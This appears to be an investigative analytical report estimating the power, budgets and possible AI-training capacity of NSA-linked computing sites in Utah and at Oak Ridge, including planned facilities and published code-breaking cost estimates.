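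The laboratory was also preparing its grid connection for a much bigger load. *Deploying Large Scale Cray XT Systems at ORNL* (Rogers, 2009), a paper for other users of Cray supercomputers, reports that the laboratory was upgrading a substation from 210 MW to 280 MW. Its largest machine, Jaguar, drew only about 7 MW, so the laboratory had power to spare for larger machines.

Even so, 200 MW was a long-range forecast, and forecasts of supercomputer power from this period were poor. In Network Computing's *Oak Ridge Plans Petaflop Supercomputer*, Thomas Zacharia, who ran the laboratory's computing program, estimated that a petaflop machine would need around 40 MW. Jaguar passed a petaflop using less than a fifth of that. The power needed for an exaflop machine was even harder to forecast. The Japanese K Computer, the world's fastest in late 2011, used 12.66 MW for 10.51 petaflops, so an exaflop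 at the same efficiency would have taken 1,200 MW. The government had told manufacturers that an exascale system could use no more than 20 MW, according to Data Center Knowledge's *LBNL Plans For the Exascale Data Center*. Bamford's 200 MW would have powered ten machines that met this limit, or one that used ten times as much.

A steady 200 MW would also have been expensive. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Rogers used for his own estimates, it would have cost $175 million a year, an eighth of the laboratory's 2008 budget. The figure is a reasonable upper limit on the power the finished building might have used, but it does not describe any computer that the NSA had or had ordered.

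#### The 25 megawatts already there

Vetter's entry for the National Security Center may provide the best public figure for classified computing capacity at Oak Ridge. He described the center's purpose as "capability computing for national defence" and listed more than 8,000 tons of chillers, enough to remove about 28 MW of heat. He did not give a building number, but Building 5300 is the obvious candidate.

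If the 25 MW facility is Building 5300, another budget must have paid for most of its power and cooling, because the reported $41 million would not have covered them. The 25 MW is a capacity, so Building 5300 could still have averaged less than 10 MW in 2022, as estimated. However, the figure makes it somewhat more likely that the laboratory's published electricity accounts leave out some of the classified load. Vetter was describing facilities "designed for exascale computing", so the 25 MW may have included equipment that the laboratory had not yet installed.

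### The 60,000 tons of cooling

Bamford wrote that the Oak Ridge computer would need 60,000 tons of cooling equipment. A ton of cooling is the rate at which a ton of ice absorbs heat if it melts over a day, or about 3.52 kilowatts, so 60,000 tons would remove 211 MW of heat. This conversion is consistent with Rogers's figure of more than 5.25 MW for each of the laboratory's new 1,500-ton chillers.

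Cooling of 211 MW is about right for a 200 MW building, but this doesn't confirm the 200 MW figure, because whoever prepared the 2009 presentation could have calculated the cooling tonnage from the power.

The same article also gives "about 60,000 tons" of cooling for Utah, in a list based on the Army Corps of Engineers' conceptual site plan. That figure looks wrong for Utah, because 60,000 tons of cooling can remove about 211 MW of heat. This is more than three times the 65 MW design load and more than twice the roughly 91 MW that the whole site would need at its peak. Bamford or an editor may have used one site's figure for the other.

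The Utah figure could also be correct if it includes a complete spare system. The site's cooling towers stand in two equal groups. If either group could cool the whole site alone, each would have 30,000 tons of cooling capacity, enough to remove 105 MW of heat, which is consistent with a 91 MW peak. Either way, the tonnage is not evidence of a secret 200 MW load in Utah, because the computers there can't give off more energy as heat than they receive as electricity.

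### Whether the laboratory built it

The laboratory probably dropped the project. In December 2009 its staff newsletter published a roundup of construction across the campus (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Super-duper*, 2009). The roundup includes a walking trail, a 35-space parking extension and a research building that still lacked approval, but not the data center, whose first 50,000 square feet were due by September 2010. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the omission, since Vetter had described the building in public three months earlier. The compilers may have left it out because it was to be privately financed and built on land the government was giving up, so the omission suggests that the project was dropped but does not prove it.

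In March 2012 Bamford still called the center a proposal. A year later Oak Ridge National Laboratory's leading open machine, Titan, was still in the older Building 5600.

The laboratory eventually installed an exaflop machine, Frontier, in an existing data center after a major renovation. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Super construction at super scale*, Frontier's 74 cabinets cover a little over 7,300 square feet and run on 30 MW. That is about 4,100 watts per square foot, more than four times the density of the earlier open data center. Frontier would have taken up 3 percent of the 230,000 square feet that the laboratory had proposed partly to accommodate an exascale computer.

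Frontier's small size explains why the open half of the building was unnecessary. The classified half probably did not go ahead either, because the electricity accounts for 2022 leave only about 20 MW for all classified computing and the laboratory's ordinary buildings together. A busy 20 MW classified center would have exceeded that, and a 200 MW one would have exceeded it many times over, unless the laboratory left the center out of the accounts.

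### The Government Computing Facility

The newer project is better documented. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility*, a fact sheet for potential contractors, describes a classified computing building of about 329,000 square feet. It would be Building 7680, in Melton Valley, a part of the laboratory south of the main campus. A two-story data center would have two data halls upstairs and electrical and cooling equipment on the floor below. A three-story wing next to it would house operators, researchers and other staff.

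The building would have 70 to 100 MW of power and cooling. The laboratory does not explain the range, which could mean 70 MW at first and 100 MW later, or that the design was unfinished. It is also unclear whether the figure covers the whole building or only the computers. At a PUE of 1.25, the same as the laboratory's open computing building, the computers could use 56 to 80 MW if the figure covers the whole building. If it covers only the computers, the building would need up to 125 MW.

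Even the lowest of these figures is close to the 60 MW that the NSA planned for its supercomputers at Fort Meade and more than twice the 25 MW that Vetter listed for the National Security Center. The higher ones exceed Utah's 65 MW. Unlike the 2008 proposal, the building would be entirely classified, and the 70 to 100 MW figure comes from the laboratory itself, not from a reporter's account of a presentation.

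The project has a building number and a procurement schedule, so it is further along than the data center ever appears to have been. In its contract notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated the contract at $200 million and expected to invite bids in October 2026 and award it in March 2027. UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy, offered builders an online briefing on May 21 and asked interested firms to request a place on its bid list. If it sent the bid documents only to those firms, outsiders might not have seen them in October.

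Any computers are several years away. In Utah, the government took three years and eight months from choosing its main contractor to finishing the site. At the same pace, a building contracted in March 2027 would be finished in late 2030. The laboratory could order the machines during construction, as it did with Frontier. Rogers's *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?* dates the start of long-lead work on the building to 2018, deliveries to September 2021 and full production to March 2023.

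#### A separate plan for private AI data centers

The Government Computing Facility is easy to confuse with a separate plan to bring commercial AI companies to Oak Ridge. In an October 2025 notice, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers*, the Department of Energy invited companies to lease federal land there. The companies would have paid for everything themselves and had a choice of two sites, a 95-acre parcel west of the laboratory and 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment plant.

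That plan has stalled. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, published in August 2026, reports that Ben Williams, a department spokesman, told Pounds the department was turning down the proposals for now and concentrating on sites in Ohio and Kentucky. His statement was about private leases, so it is no reason to think the classified building has been delayed.

### What $200 million would pay for

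Two hundred million dollars is very little for a building planned to have 70 to 100 MW of power. It comes to $2 million to $2.9 million per megawatt, while a common rule of thumb for commercial data centers is at least $10 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. The table applies that rule, and the costs per megawatt of the NSA's two earlier projects, to the planned power. The total for Fort Meade is the $896 million that Bamford reported.

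| Basis for the estimate | Cost per megawatt | Cost of 70 to 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| The contract notice | $2.0–2.9 million | $200 million |
| Fort Meade, electrical work only | $3.75 million | $260–375 million |
| Commercial rule of thumb | $10 million | $700 million–1 billion |
| Fort Meade, whole project | $15 million | $1.0–1.5 billion |
| Utah, whole project | $23.5 million | $1.6–2.4 billion |

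The electrical work alone would cost more than $200 million at the Fort Meade rate, and that rate is about 15 years old. The contract therefore can't cover the whole facility unless the estimate is badly wrong.

The $200 million would be a more sensible price for the building without most of its equipment. For 329,000 square feet, it works out to about $610 per square foot, roughly three times what Building 5300 reportedly cost per square foot two decades earlier. That could plausibly pay for the structure, the secure offices and two mostly empty halls. The laboratory or its sponsor might buy the transformers, switchgear and chillers separately, as owners often do when these take years to arrive. Another contract could cover any new cables to the substation.

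The laboratory may also plan to install the power in stages, as it did in 2008. In the fact sheet, it promises a data center that can "scale to meet evolving computing needs". At $10 million per megawatt, $200 million would buy a first stage of at most 20 MW. The building might then open with less power than the laboratory's existing classified center and take years to reach 70 MW.

The figure may also be a placeholder. The laboratory published it before inviting bids and before deciding whether to reserve the contract for small businesses. The electrical capacity of 70 to 100 MW is a much better guide to computing power, because the engineers have to settle it early to design the building.

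### The electricity supply and the environmental review

The existing grid connection may be nearly enough for the new building. The substation Rogers described is number 7640, and the new building is number 7680. The laboratory numbers its buildings by area, so the two are probably close together.

The laboratory's 2022 forecasts for 2030 implied an average load of a little under 100 MW for the whole site, excluding this building. Another 100 MW would bring that to about 200 MW, still below the substation's 280 MW rating. The actual margin is less than 80 MW, because peak load exceeds average load and some of the transformers may be spares. But to supply the building, the laboratory might need only short new lines and some extra equipment at the substation, which outsiders could easily miss.

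The electricity use would be much harder to hide. A steady 70 MW is about 613,000 MWh a year, more than the whole laboratory used in 2023. If the laboratory includes the building in its annual energy reports, the reported total will more than double as the machines reach full load. If the total barely changes after the building opens, either the halls are mostly empty or the laboratory has left them out of its reports.

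An environmental review could reveal more, and sooner, because federal agencies normally have to consider the environmental effects of a large project before they build it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* of March 2026 covers a different new building in Melton Valley, the planned 21,200-square-foot Talon research facility. The department excused Talon from a detailed study because it was for small-scale research and would not require major changes to existing infrastructure.

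The Government Computing Facility would be 15 times the size of Talon and could double the laboratory's electricity use, so it should be harder to excuse from a full study on those grounds. Such a study would normally cover the power lines, backup generators and cooling water, even if the department withheld the building's purpose. The planned water use would be especially helpful because it would allow the same kind of calculation that Bluffdale's water bills do.

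### Who the sponsor is

The laboratory calls the facility a "strategic partnership project" and does not name the partner. The term means work that a Department of Energy laboratory does for an outside sponsor, at the sponsor's expense. The department's own programs, including nuclear weapons, are therefore unlikely to be the main customer, though they could share the building. Because the sponsor pays, the construction money should be in another agency's budget, where it may be classified.

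The building has to meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms used to handle their most sensitive information. The sponsor must therefore work with such information, but it could be one of many organizations, since the armed services and other departments also have rooms built to this standard.

The NSA is the most likely user of the building. Reporters have linked it to classified supercomputing at Oak Ridge since 2012, and the laboratory was looking for more classified space as early as 2008. Few agencies could use 70 to 100 MW in one building, and the NSA has already planned two computing centers of about that size. The fact sheet gives the purpose as classified research and development "to support data analysis", which suits an agency that sorts through intercepted communications.

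That wording would suit other intelligence agencies just as well. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, has an obvious use for large numbers of AI accelerators. The sponsor could also be military, since the laboratory says its computing serves "defense, intelligence, and strategic deterrence".

Oak Ridge has also long run computers for other agencies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources* lists petascale centers there for the National Science Foundation and, in partnership, for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Neither agency is a likely sponsor of a building for intelligence work, but their centers show that a large outside customer at Oak Ridge need not be the NSA. Vetter's slides list the "Intelligence Community" as a sponsor of his research group, again without specifying the agency. That funding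 was for research and has no direct connection with either building.

Several agencies could also be sharing the cost. The name "Government Computing Facility" is unusually broad, and the building would have "multi-level security", which lets people with different clearances use the same facility. Two separate halls would make it easier to keep two agencies' machines apart, but they would be just as useful to a single agency that wanted to replace one computer while the other kept running.

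The NSA is more likely than not to be one of the sponsors, but it is much less certain that it is the only one. This judgment depends mostly on the agency's reported history at Oak Ridge, which comes from the same unnamed sources as the story of Building 5300. Anyone who rejects Bamford's account has much less reason to think the sponsor is the NSA rather than another intelligence agency.

The construction documents might narrow the list of possible sponsors. Under the directive, an accrediting official has to approve the secure areas before anyone can use them, and the builder's security plan may identify that official's agency. If that agency turned out to be the Department of Energy, which has its own intelligence office, the sponsor would still be unknown.

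## What budgets and contracts say about the machines inside

The NSA's buildings in Utah and at Oak Ridge could hold almost any kind of computer. Outsiders have studied the agency's spending and its suppliers' announcements to learn which kind they contain. These records describe several machines but give locations for hardly any of them.

### The leaked 2013 budget

The most detailed public record of the NSA's spending comes from a 178-page summary of the American intelligence budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The Washington Post obtained the summary from him and reported on it in August 2013. According to the Post's story in the Press Herald, the budget for fiscal year 2013 was $52.6 billion, and the NSA's share was about $10.8 billion, or a fifth. FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*, from a group that follows government secrecy,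 noted that earlier estimates had already put the agency's budget at about $10 billion, so the new information was in the figures for individual programs.

Two of those lines concern code-breaking. Adrian and colleagues pointed them out in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, their 2015 paper on internet encryption. The request raised "cryptanalytic IT services" by about $100 million, to $247 million, and "cryptanalysis and exploitation services program C" by a similar amount, to $360 million. Together the two lines made up less than 6 percent of the NSA's budget.

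The first line is the closest thing to a public budget for code-breaking computers. Titan, the fastest American supercomputer of the time, cost $94 million, so $247 million would have bought two or three Titans if spent on nothing else. The line probably also paid for software, maintenance and staff. Other lines may have paid for computers too, including the storage in Utah, so the agency may have spent more than $247 million on computing that year. Both lines give a purpose but no location, and Program C could be almost anything.

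### Why later budgets cannot be divided by site

The government has published its total intelligence spending every year since 2007, but not how the agencies use the money. Congress sets the individual amounts in a classified schedule that accompanies each intelligence authorization act. No budget summary comparable to the one leaked in 2013 has leaked since, so the best figures are more than a decade old.

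A newer budget leak might not help much, because a program line for code-breaking computers could fund machines at Fort Meade, Utah or Oak Ridge. The NSA would pay the Oak Ridge laboratory for a strategic partnership project, perhaps in one sum covering computers, staff and electricity. The construction budget does list projects by location, but it leaves out the price of the computers.

### The machines on public record

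The TOP500 supercomputer list includes seven NSA machines, dating from 1993 to 1996. The fastest, a CM-5 made by Thinking Machines, ran at 30.4 gigaflops (billions of operations a second), and all seven combined ran at about 61. In double-precision arithmetic, a single H100 GPU is several hundred times as fast as all seven combined. TOP500 doesn't give the machines' city, but they predate both the Utah site and the reported Oak Ridge program. Owners choose whether to submit results, so the gap after 1996 means only that the NSA stopped taking part.

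Bamford wrote in 2012 that Cray, an American supercomputer maker, was working on the NSA's next step, a machine called Cascade, with help from a $250 million contract from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Cray later sold the design openly as the XC30. DARPA's money paid for development, so the contract does not show that the NSA received a Cascade or installed one in Building 5300.

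Bamford links the agency to the building. In a passage that a blog reposted in *NSA Decryption Multipurpose Research* (2014), he writes that the supercomputer center there honors George Cotter, the NSA's retired chief scientist. A former employee could contradict this specific detail if it were wrong, but it doesn't show the computers' make or speed.

#### WindsorGreen

The fullest public description of an American code-breaking computer comes from an unprotected backup drive at New York University, where in December 2016 a security researcher found hundreds of pages on a machine called WindsorGreen. The Intercept's *NYU accidentally exposed military code breaking computer project to entire internet* (2017) describes WindsorGreen as a joint project of the university, IBM and the Defense Department. The papers date from 2005 to 2012, and IBM's progress estimates suggest that the machine could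 not have been ready before 2014.

WindsorGreen uses an ASIC, a chip designed for a single task. The chip is the second generation of the one in an earlier machine, WindsorBlue. IBM moved from a 90-nanometer manufacturing process to a 32-nanometer one, which fits more circuitry into the same area. It expected at least twice the performance from half the area, and aimed to halve the power as well. If IBM met these goals, WindsorGreen could do four times as much code-breaking as WindsorBlue on the same electricity supply.

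These figures are for one chip. The Intercept gives no speed or power draw for the whole machine, both of which would depend on how many chips the buyer ordered. Bruce Schneier called the story "frustratingly short on details" (Schneier, in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*). The experts who examined the papers were still impressed. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, guessed that the machine would be "many orders of magnitude" faster at code-breaking than the fastest he knew of. Çetin Kaya Koç, who leads a cryptography laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said it went beyond anything available to companies or universities.

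Huang also explained why good encryption would withstand even a hundredfold gain in speed. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of keys to try, so a machine 100 times as fast can search keys less than seven digits longer in the same time. Older or weaker methods were at greater risk, and another expert thought the most likely use was guessing the passwords that protect files.

The papers do not name the NSA. The case for its involvement is still strong, because a British intelligence document from the Snowden files describes Cyclops, an apparent predecessor, as jointly developed by the NSA and IBM. Nothing ties WindsorGreen to Utah or Oak Ridge. The only locations mentioned are abroad, and both relate to the older WindsorBlue. British intelligence considered installing a WindsorBlue at its Benhall site, and Norway reportedly bought a system based on it.

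### Computing at Fort Meade and in hired data centers

The NSA also pays for high-performance computers outside both sites. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $2B GreenLake contract with the National Security Agency* (2021) announced a ten-year deal worth $2 billion, with service to begin in 2022. HPE owns and runs the computers, and the NSA pays to use them. They are in a data center owned by QTS, a company that rents out such space, but HPE did not say which one.

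Washington Technology's *HPE touts $2B NSA high-performance computing contract* (2021) calls the contract's $2 billion value "potential," so the NSA may spend less. Spread evenly over ten years, the full amount would come to $200 million a year.

The $2 billion HPE contract is also the clearest public evidence that the NSA has hardware for AI. HPE said that the service combined two of its server lines, Apollo and ProLiant, to process large volumes of data and support "deep learning and artificial intelligence capabilities". Only some Apollo models hold GPUs, and HPE gave no numbers. A crude upper limit is 50,000 H100 GPUs, assuming each costs about $40,000 including its share of a server. The real number must be far lower, since the fee also covers hosting, electricity, staff and ordinary servers.

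The agency has rented even more computing from Amazon. HPCwire's *HPE wins 2B GreenLake HPC as a service deal with NSA* (2021) mentions a $10 billion cloud contract, code-named WildandStormy, that Amazon's cloud division had recently won. With contracts like these, the agency can train or run AI models without using its own buildings.

The NSA also planned 60 MW of computers at Fort Meade, so when a supplier announces an NSA supercomputer without giving its location, Fort Meade is the most natural guess.

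### The cost of breaking a common key exchange

The 2015 paper also shows how much can be inferred from spending. It concerns Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each picks a secret number, combines it with a prime number that both know, and sends only the result. An eavesdropper has to reverse that calculation, which is called finding a discrete logarithm.

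Most of the attack's computation is done once for each prime, in two stages. Sieving collects an enormous set of equations, and linear algebra then solves them. Adrian and colleagues estimated that breaking the most widely shared 1,024-bit prime would expose about two-thirds of the servers for one common type of VPN (an encrypted private connection) and a quarter of the servers for SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely.

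They put the one-time work at 45 million core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. They then estimated the cost as follows:

1. Sieving would take 10 million core-years on ordinary processors. Special chips would do it much more cheaply. Three million of them at $2 each, plus $2 million for design, come to $8 million for a machine that finishes in a year.
2. The linear algebra would take 35 million core-years. Titan, with 300,000 cores, would need 117 years, so finishing in one year would take $11 billion worth of Titans.
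3. Research on a similar problem suggested that special hardware could cut the cost of this stage by a factor of 80. That brings $11 billion down to about $140 million, or in the paper's more cautious wording, "hundreds of millions of dollars".

Members of the team repeated the estimate on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2015), writing that a machine that could break one prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars. That looked affordable beside a $10 billion budget, and the two $100 million increases for code-breaking were about the right size. Adrian and colleagues concluded that the NSA could plausibly have built such a machine, but they did not claim to have found a payment for it.

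The researchers later lowered their figures sharply, after better software and mathematics made a smaller version of the calculation much easier than they had expected.

| | 2015 estimate | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| One-time work | 45 million core-years | about 6 million core-years |
| Linear algebra on Titan | 117 years | about 4 years |
| Special hardware for sieving | $8 million | $8 million |
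| Special hardware for linear algebra | hundreds of millions of dollars | about $5 million |

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still gives the older figure of 45 million core-years and cites it alongside the leaked budget increases. The revised figures make it more likely that the NSA broke the prime, but they also make the budget increases less useful as evidence, because a $13 million machine would have taken up 5 percent of the $247 million line and the agency could have bought it without any increase. Even the revised figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, since they extrapolate from much smaller calculations.

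Cryptographers now commonly believe that the attack is within a government's reach. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) describes this as "well understood", but it shares several authors with the 2015 paper and so adds little independent support.

This particular breakthrough would not have needed a giant building or Utah's storage. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* puts the attacker's lookup table for one 1,024-bit prime at a little over 6 terabytes, which would fit on two of the disks on sale when the NSA was fitting out the Utah halls.

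### What the leaked files add about Oak Ridge

Snowden's files describe an NSA system that sends intercepted VPN traffic to a bank of powerful computers and gets the keys back. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian and colleagues, says these computers were at NSA headquarters and in a data center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The researchers cite three leaked documents for this claim. One is *TURMOIL VPN Processing* (2009), a set of NSA slides whose diagrams include a box for "HPC Resources" (high-performance computing) but give no location. The claim must therefore rest on the other two, which are pages from an internal NSA wiki. An internal page would be better evidence than Bamford's unnamed officials, because the agency wrote it for its own staff. But the researchers were writing three years after Bamford's article and may have used it to interpret a vaguer reference in the wiki.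 Their claim makes an NSA presence at Oak Ridge more believable but does not confirm it.

According to the slides, two live collection systems made about 70,000 requests for keys over nine days in October 2009 and got about 17,000 responses, or roughly 1,900 responses a day. Adrian and colleagues estimate that each discrete logarithm takes 30 core-days once the one-time work is complete. If that work was already done and each response required a logarithm, the NSA would have needed about 57,000 ordinary cores running constantly. Jaguar had about 224,000 cores and drew 7 MW. At the same efficiency, 57,000 cores would have drawn under 2 MW.

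According to another leaked document, the agency aimed for a much higher rate of 100,000 keys an hour. By the same calculation, that would take 72 million cores and more than 2,000 MW. No NSA site has close to that much power. The agency must have been counting on special chips, or on getting most keys in some way that needed less computing, such as stealing passwords. So even a very ambitious code-breaking target is a poor guide to the size of the agency's computers.

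### Why the machines are not interchangeable

The NSA could not switch disks, code-breaking chips or AI accelerators to one another's work just by changing the software.

A storage server is mostly disks. Its processor finds data, checks it for errors and passes it on, which takes little arithmetic. If the NSA filled the Utah facility with such servers, it could store an enormous amount of data but would have almost no capacity to train a model on it.

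Guessing keys or passwords takes a great deal of simple arithmetic on whole numbers and individual bits. Each guess involves little data and doesn't depend on the others, so the NSA can give every chip its own range of keys and collect the answers at the end. A designer can therefore leave out large memories and fast links and use the space for more guessing circuits. This makes a chip like WindsorGreen's very fast at this job and nearly useless for others.

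Training an AI model requires the features that designer left out. The chip mostly multiplies large tables of low-precision numbers with fractional parts, and the model has to be in memory during this work. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers have to split the model across several chips, which then exchange results at every training step. If the links between them are slow, these expensive chips are idle much of the time.

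Some code-breaking is more like this. In the attack on Diffie-Hellman, the linear algebra stage has 5.2 billion equations that the machine must solve together, so it needs plenty of memory and fast links. But its arithmetic uses exact whole numbers hundreds of digits long, which add greatly to the computation. In the 2015 estimates, the same stage of an attack on 1,024-bit RSA has more equations, 8.7 billion, but takes only 120,000 core-years instead of 35 million, largely because its entries are all zeros and ones. A machine built for either calculation could have a network that suits AI but processors that don't.

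AI hardware can substitute for codebreaking hardware more easily than the reverse. GPUs are good at guessing passwords, and hobbyists and criminals have long used them for it. If the NSA bought 10,000 AI accelerators, it might be planning to train models, run models that others had trained, or break passwords.

### AI accelerators since 2025

No public budget request, contract or official statement from 2025 or 2026 shows the government buying AI accelerators for the Utah Data Center or for classified machines at Oak Ridge. Such a purchase would not appear in the NSA's construction requests or in the published parts of the intelligence authorization acts.

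The publicly documented accelerators at Oak Ridge are in machines used for open research. One of these machines, Frontier, contains more than 37,000 AMD GPUs. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two more AMD-based systems for open research at the laboratory, Lux and Discovery. A shipment of chips to Oak Ridge is therefore not evidence of a classified program. The laboratory has not said what machines the Government Computing Facility will contain.

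A purchase probably wouldn't be hard to hide, which makes the lack of evidence less meaningful. Ten thousand H100s, which need about 10 MW, would cost around $400 million at the price assumed above. That is more than the cryptanalytic IT line in 2013 but less than 4 percent of the NSA's budget that year, and the agency could spread the cost over several years. The chips wouldn't stand out in sales records either, because they would make up about 1 percent of the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

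## How much AI training the two sites could support

The electricity figures can show how much AI training each site could support if its owner filled it with AI accelerators, though there is no public evidence that either site has any.

### From megawatts to FLOP

The estimate takes two steps:

Accelerators = site power × share given to AI ÷ (PUE × power per accelerator)

Training FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × fraction of peak speed achieved × seconds

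The power per accelerator includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and the network. The fraction of peak performance achieved is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose the Utah site draws 65 MW in total and uses all of it for H100s:

1. At a PUE of 1.3, 50 MW reaches the computers.
2. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kW, so 50 MW runs about 36,000 of them.
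3. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, together they perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The PUE is halfway between the two peak values that Epoch AI assumes for different kinds of operator. The 1.4 kW figure starts from the H100's rating of 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives 1.27 kW. Switches and management computers add about 14 percent in Epoch AI's breakdown of a newer Nvidia system, and the same allowance would bring the H100 to 1.45 kW.

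Chips in use draw less power than they are rated for. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts an H100 and its share of the server at about 1 kW during real jobs. Rated power is the right basis for calculating how many chips a power supply can support, but a measured average load could come from more chips than the ratings imply.

#### The same sum with newer chips

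The H100 went on sale in 2022, and anyone filling a site today would probably buy more efficient chips. Colossus 2, an AI data center that SpaceX runs in Tennessee, uses more recent hardware. Epoch AI expects the finished site to match 1,824,000 H100s on 1,531 MW of IT load, or about 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. Parshall's corresponding figure for one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers is 0.66 kW, or 0.75 kW with the same allowance for the network.

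Developers have also switched to 8-bit arithmetic for most of the largest training runs, as far as Epoch AI knows. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. With both changes, the same 65 MW would power about 60,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the H100 result.

### Four loads and what they could train

The table shows both versions of the calculation for Utah and the Government Computing Facility. Utah's full supply appears twice because the 65 MW is probably for the computers alone but may be for the whole site. In the Oak Ridge rows, the planned 70 to 100 MW is assumed to cover the whole building, and the PUE of 1.25 is taken from the laboratory's open computing building.

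| Site and load | IT load | H100s, 16-bit, 90 days | Recent chips, 8-bit, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 30 MW inferred from water | 23 MW | 16,000 chips, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27,000 H100-equivalents, 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utah, 65 MW for the whole site | 50 MW | 36,000 chips, 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 H100-equivalents, 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utah, 65 MW for the computers | 65 MW | 46,000 chips, 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 77,000 H100-equivalents, 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
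| Government Computing Facility, 70 MW | 56 MW | 40,000 chips, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 67,000 H100-equivalents, 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Government Computing Facility, 100 MW | 80 MW | 57,000 chips, 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 95,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Every row assumes that accelerators use the whole IT load, but no public evidence supports this for either site. In Utah, it would mean the NSA had removed the storage the site was reportedly built for. The Government Computing Facility does not exist yet.

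Filling either site would also be expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT load. At that rate, 65 MW of AI hardware would cost about $1.7 billion, more than Congress authorized for the entire Utah project and about 16 percent of the NSA's 2013 budget. Even spread over several years, that spending would be much harder to hide than a purchase of 10,000 chips.

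The 30 MW in the first row is an average, unlike the capacity figures in the other rows. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site that averages 30 MW might therefore have equipment for 38 to 50 MW, and could do more than the table shows if it ran at full capacity for three months.

Building 5300, the existing classified building at Oak Ridge, could support much less training. Its load in 2022 was probably under 10 MW. Ten megawatts of recent chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

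### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how much each input could change the result if the others stayed the same. The range for the fraction of peak speed is an assumption, and the other ranges come from figures in this and earlier sections.

| Input | Range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the IT load given to AI | 0 to 100 percent | unlimited |
| Length of the run | 30 to 330 days | 11 |
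| IT load in Utah | 23 to 65 MW | 2.8 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load | 480 to 1,190 | 2.5 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Fraction of peak speed achieved | 30 to 50 percent | 1.7 |
| PUE | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 |

The results depend most on the share of IT load given to AI, which is also the input outsiders know least about. If 5 percent of Utah's IT load goes to accelerators, the results in the table shrink by a factor of 20, and if none does, they fall to zero. A better estimate of the PUE would hardly help.

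The low figure for chips comes from Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. The NSA would not buy Huawei's chips, but any Nvidia accelerators it still had from before the H100 would be about as inefficient.

A very long training run may be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money, so there is a practical limit on how long a run should last. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates for hardware, methods and spending. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. An agency with a fixed budget and chips it cannot replace would gain only better methods by waiting. Parshall assumes that methods improve threefold a year, so the formula gives a limit of about 11 months, which is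 the 330 days in the table.

### Comparison with the largest AI data centers

Even if fully converted, either site would be much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 MW of IT load and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Utah's 65 MW is about 6 percent of New Carlisle's load, and the Government Computing Facility's 80 MW would be about 8 percent.

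Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity because it gets more computing out of each megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at only 7 percent of Colossus 2's. A converted Utah site would have 77,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Horinger, and would use less than half as much power as Horinger.

Two years ago the same site would have ranked near the top. By Epoch AI's count, the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 that September, and it has since doubled about every seven months. The NSA's sites would not appear in such a ranking in any case, because Epoch AI mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW.

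#### Comparison with the largest training runs

The government sites compare better when measured in FLOP. The largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Utah could come close to that in 90 days if all 65 MW went to recent chips, and the Government Computing Facility could pass it at 100 MW.

But this is partly because the public record is out of date. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models, and Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, a leading run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. The Government Computing Facility would need just over two years to complete such a run at 100 MW, and Utah would need more than two and a half. Both times are far beyond the 11-month limit,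 so neither site alone could keep up with the leading developers.

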